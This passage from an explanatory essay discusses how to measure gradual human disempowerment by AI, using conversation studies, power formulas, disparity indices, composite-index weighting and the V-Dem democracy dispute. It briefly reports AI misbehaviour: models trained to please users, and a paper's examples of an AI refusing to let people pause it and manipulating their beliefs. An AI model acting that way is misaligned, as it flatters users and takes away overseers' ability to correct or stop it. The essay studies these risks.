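To look for a trend, the researchers rated more than 500,000 older conversations on which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects doesn't fully explain it. But people who leave feedback are not typical users, and the mix of people leaving it may have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people would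 have clicked to complain about them, and personal conversations would have become a larger share of the sample.

Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment. Their ratings were below average only when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. A company that trained its models to please users could make the problem worse, and it would not see this in its customer satisfaction scores.

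The study deals with the main objection better than a count of usage could, because it examines what happens in conversations. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost nothing that matters to them. However, the raters saw only the text, so they might not be able to distinguish a busy person who knows what she wants to say from someone who has stopped thinking for himself if both ask for the same script.

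A more basic limit is that situational disempowerment differs from the structural loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Under the situational definition, a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values within it. An entire population could be empowered in this sense and still have no effect on its government. Sharma and colleagues accept this and call structural disempowerment more permanent and pervasive. They expect the two kinds to overlap where teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, since the work would then express the team's distorted values.

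Anthropic could turn the study into a yearly series. The researchers have published their prompts, so other companies could produce comparable figures from their own chats. But each company would be reporting on its own product, and outsiders can't read the conversations. The AI model that does the rating would also have to stay the same, or be recalibrated like the reference gases on Mauna Loa, because a stricter model would raise the figures even if the conversations hadn't changed.

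### Power as a range of outcomes

Theorists have tried to define power precisely enough to calculate it. The basic idea is that an agent's power is the range of outcomes it can bring about. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain result,

power = log₂(number of outcomes the agent can choose between).

A mayor who can choose among eight budgets has 3 bits of power. If AI systems rule out all but two before she sees them, she has 1 bit, even though she still signs the budget. This measure would capture the agenda control that a record of votes doesn't show.

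Other versions average how well a person could achieve each of many possible goals if she acted as well as possible, so they don't require knowing what she actually wants. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds measures of human power in this way and proposes that AI systems use them to preserve people's power and manage its distribution fairly. The paper lists side effects, including an AI that sometimes refuses to let people pause it and one that manipulates their beliefs. It doesn't cover a person's ability to affect what other people can achieve, so it leaves out most of politics.

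The forum post gives a counterexample to measures of this kind. If an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe, with 1,024 unexplained buttons, she has 10 bits of power by such a measure. But she isn't particularly empowered, because she can't bring about an outcome she has chosen. A useful measure has to include what people understand, so the post suggests asking how well people can predict what a system will do.

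*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal index for someone who takes advice from an AI:

disempowerment = what the person could attain alone − what they can expect to attain with the adviser.

The person's original goals determine the value of the results with and without AI. Suppose Ana and Ben could each attain 60 points alone (another invented figure). If Ana attains 75 with the AI, her disempowerment is −15, so the AI has helped her. If Ben attains 50, his is 10. The formula distinguishes them because it compares these results instead of measuring how much each person uses AI.

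The index's first term is hard to estimate. Ben has used AI for years, and nobody knows what he would have achieved without it. Employers could estimate this with trials in which some people work without AI, as METR did for programmers, but no one can run such a trial on a whole society. The paper also leaves for future work the case where the adviser changes what the person wants, which worries Sahoo most.

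### The AI Power Disparity Index

A group of researchers in computing, philosophy and social science proposed the AI Power Disparity Index in 2025 to track who holds power over whom as AI spreads. They start with four groups: universities, civil society (which includes the general public), technology companies and governments. For each pair, the index would describe the power of one group over the other in six respects:

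- the resources it has, such as data or money;
- the means by which it uses them, such as funding research or passing laws;
- which of the other group's actions it can affect;
- how much it changes the likelihood of those actions;
- what exerting influence costs it;
- what complying costs the other group.

Four groups have 12 such relationships, counting each direction separately, so the index would need at least 72 entries. The designers have published a framework but no values. They recommend choosing the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers change little between rounds.

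The index's designers would publish profiles of each group, assessments of each relationship and a written report. Despite the name, they don't want to reduce a group's total power to a single number, because its different aspects may not be comparable. They also don't aim to eliminate every disparity, since governments ought to have more power to make rules than companies do.

The index might give a good picture of power concentrating in a few companies. It is less suited to gradual disempowerment because it covers only the power that people and their organisations hold over each other. If a company's directors began to approve whatever an AI model recommended, the company would still have its money, data and influence over governments, so none of the 72 entries would need to change. Kulveit and colleagues single out this possibility that power passes to AI systems and not merely to a small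 group of people.

### Three components, three answers

No candidate covers the whole subject, which is a reason to combine several. Suppose an index has three components, each set at 100 in its first year: people's share of income, the rate at which they catch planted errors, and the range of things an ordinary person can get done with AI's help. Ten years later they stand at 90, 40 and 130. These figures and the weights in the last row are invented.

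| Method | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (90 + 40 + 130) ÷ 3 | 87 |
| Geometric mean | ∛(90 × 40 × 130) | 78 |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.6 × 130 | 104 |

The geometric mean is lowest because, as in the Living Planet Index, it is very sensitive to a steep fall. With the last set of weights, the index shows people becoming slightly more powerful. If the other two components share the remaining weight equally, the index rises whenever the third has more than about 54% of the weight. The weight someone gives the third component depends on how far they think AI's help makes up for lost control, which is what the index was supposed to measure.

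Sahoo's Cultural Human Influence Index has the same problem. It would be a weighted sum of four parts:

- how much popular culture people create;
- how much of the selection and recommendation people do;
- how much people interact with each other instead of with AI;
- how diverse AI-made and AI-selected culture is.

Sahoo would have each jurisdiction choose its own weights through citizens' assemblies. The democratic case for this is good, since the weights are value judgements. But two countries with identical data could then report opposite trends, and a global average of their figures would be hard to interpret.

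A single figure also does not show how influence is distributed among people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale for human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence) and acknowledges this limitation. A society in which a thousand executives direct all the AI systems might score fairly high.

### A dispute about democracy

Political scientists have tried for decades to measure a similar concept, democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks thousands of experts to rate countries on questions such as how free their elections and media are. Several experts usually answer each question, and a statistical model adjusts for some being stricter than others. V-Dem's global averages have fallen over roughly the past decade, and many people cite them as evidence that democracy is in decline.

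In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned that evidence. They collected indicators that need little expert judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a global decline over the same decade. If governments were tilting elections in their favour, ruling parties should have been losing less often, but they weren't. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they had read so much about democratic decline. They accepted that democracy could be declining in ways that only judgement can detect, but thought the existing evidence didn't show that it was.

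The V-Dem team replied that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of democracy. A government can intimidate judges and journalists without cancelling an election or abolishing a term limit, and its party may still lose elections. Choosing and combining objective indicators also takes judgement. The team also argued that growing pessimism among its experts did not convincingly explain the pattern in its data.

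There is no independent measure of the true level of democracy that could settle the dispute. The V-Dem team is right that the simple indicators are too narrow, and Little and Meng are right to worry about a bias that many experts might share. V-Dem's model can correct for one expert who is stricter than the others, but a change of mood among all of them would be much harder to correct for.

An expert-rated index of disempowerment would be more exposed to this problem. V-Dem's experts can compare a country with its own past and with its neighbours, but nobody has seen a society that AI has disempowered. The experts rating disempowerment would also follow the same alarming news about AI. Purely objective measures would have the opposite fault. For example, Ben's employer can count his approvals but can't tell from them that he has stopped reading the files.

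### Several series instead of one number

V-Dem publishes its components as well as its summary indices, so a reader can see whether elections or the media caused a decline. A similar approach would suit disempowerment, and *Tracking AI Influence*, a website about gradual disempowerment, already presents several indicators of AI's role in society side by side. Sahoo's plan uses a composite index, but it would also require regulators to start a review if any one of the four parts fell by more than a set amount within a year. With the invented figures above, such a rule could have triggered a review over the fall from 100 to 40, even though the index stood at 104.

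People notice a single number. Few would remember six lines on a dashboard, and a politician could quote whichever line suited their argument. But a composite index of disempowerment would probably attract the same kind of attention as the Living Planet Index, with most readers misunderstanding the headline figure and a long dispute about how to calculate it.

A small set of series could still have one headline indicator. The strongest candidate is the rate at which people catch planted errors, if researchers measured it the same way every year in a few important jobs, such as checking medical scans or benefit claims. A result like "Staff caught 43 of 50 errors" needs no explanation. Researchers could also use the rate to grade individual hospitals and government offices, which could act on a bad result. Labour's share of income would add a long record that covers the whole economy, though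 it reflects much besides AI. Repeated studies of conversations would cover private life.

None of these would show whether people could take back control if they wanted to. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test this, which would mean keeping enough skilled people to run things without AI. A tax office could work without AI for one day each year and publish how much of its normal work it completed.

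These tests have to start before the skills are gone. The US government can calculate labour's share of income back to 1947 from the accounts it kept, but measuring how well people catch errors in 2026 requires planting errors in the work they review that year.
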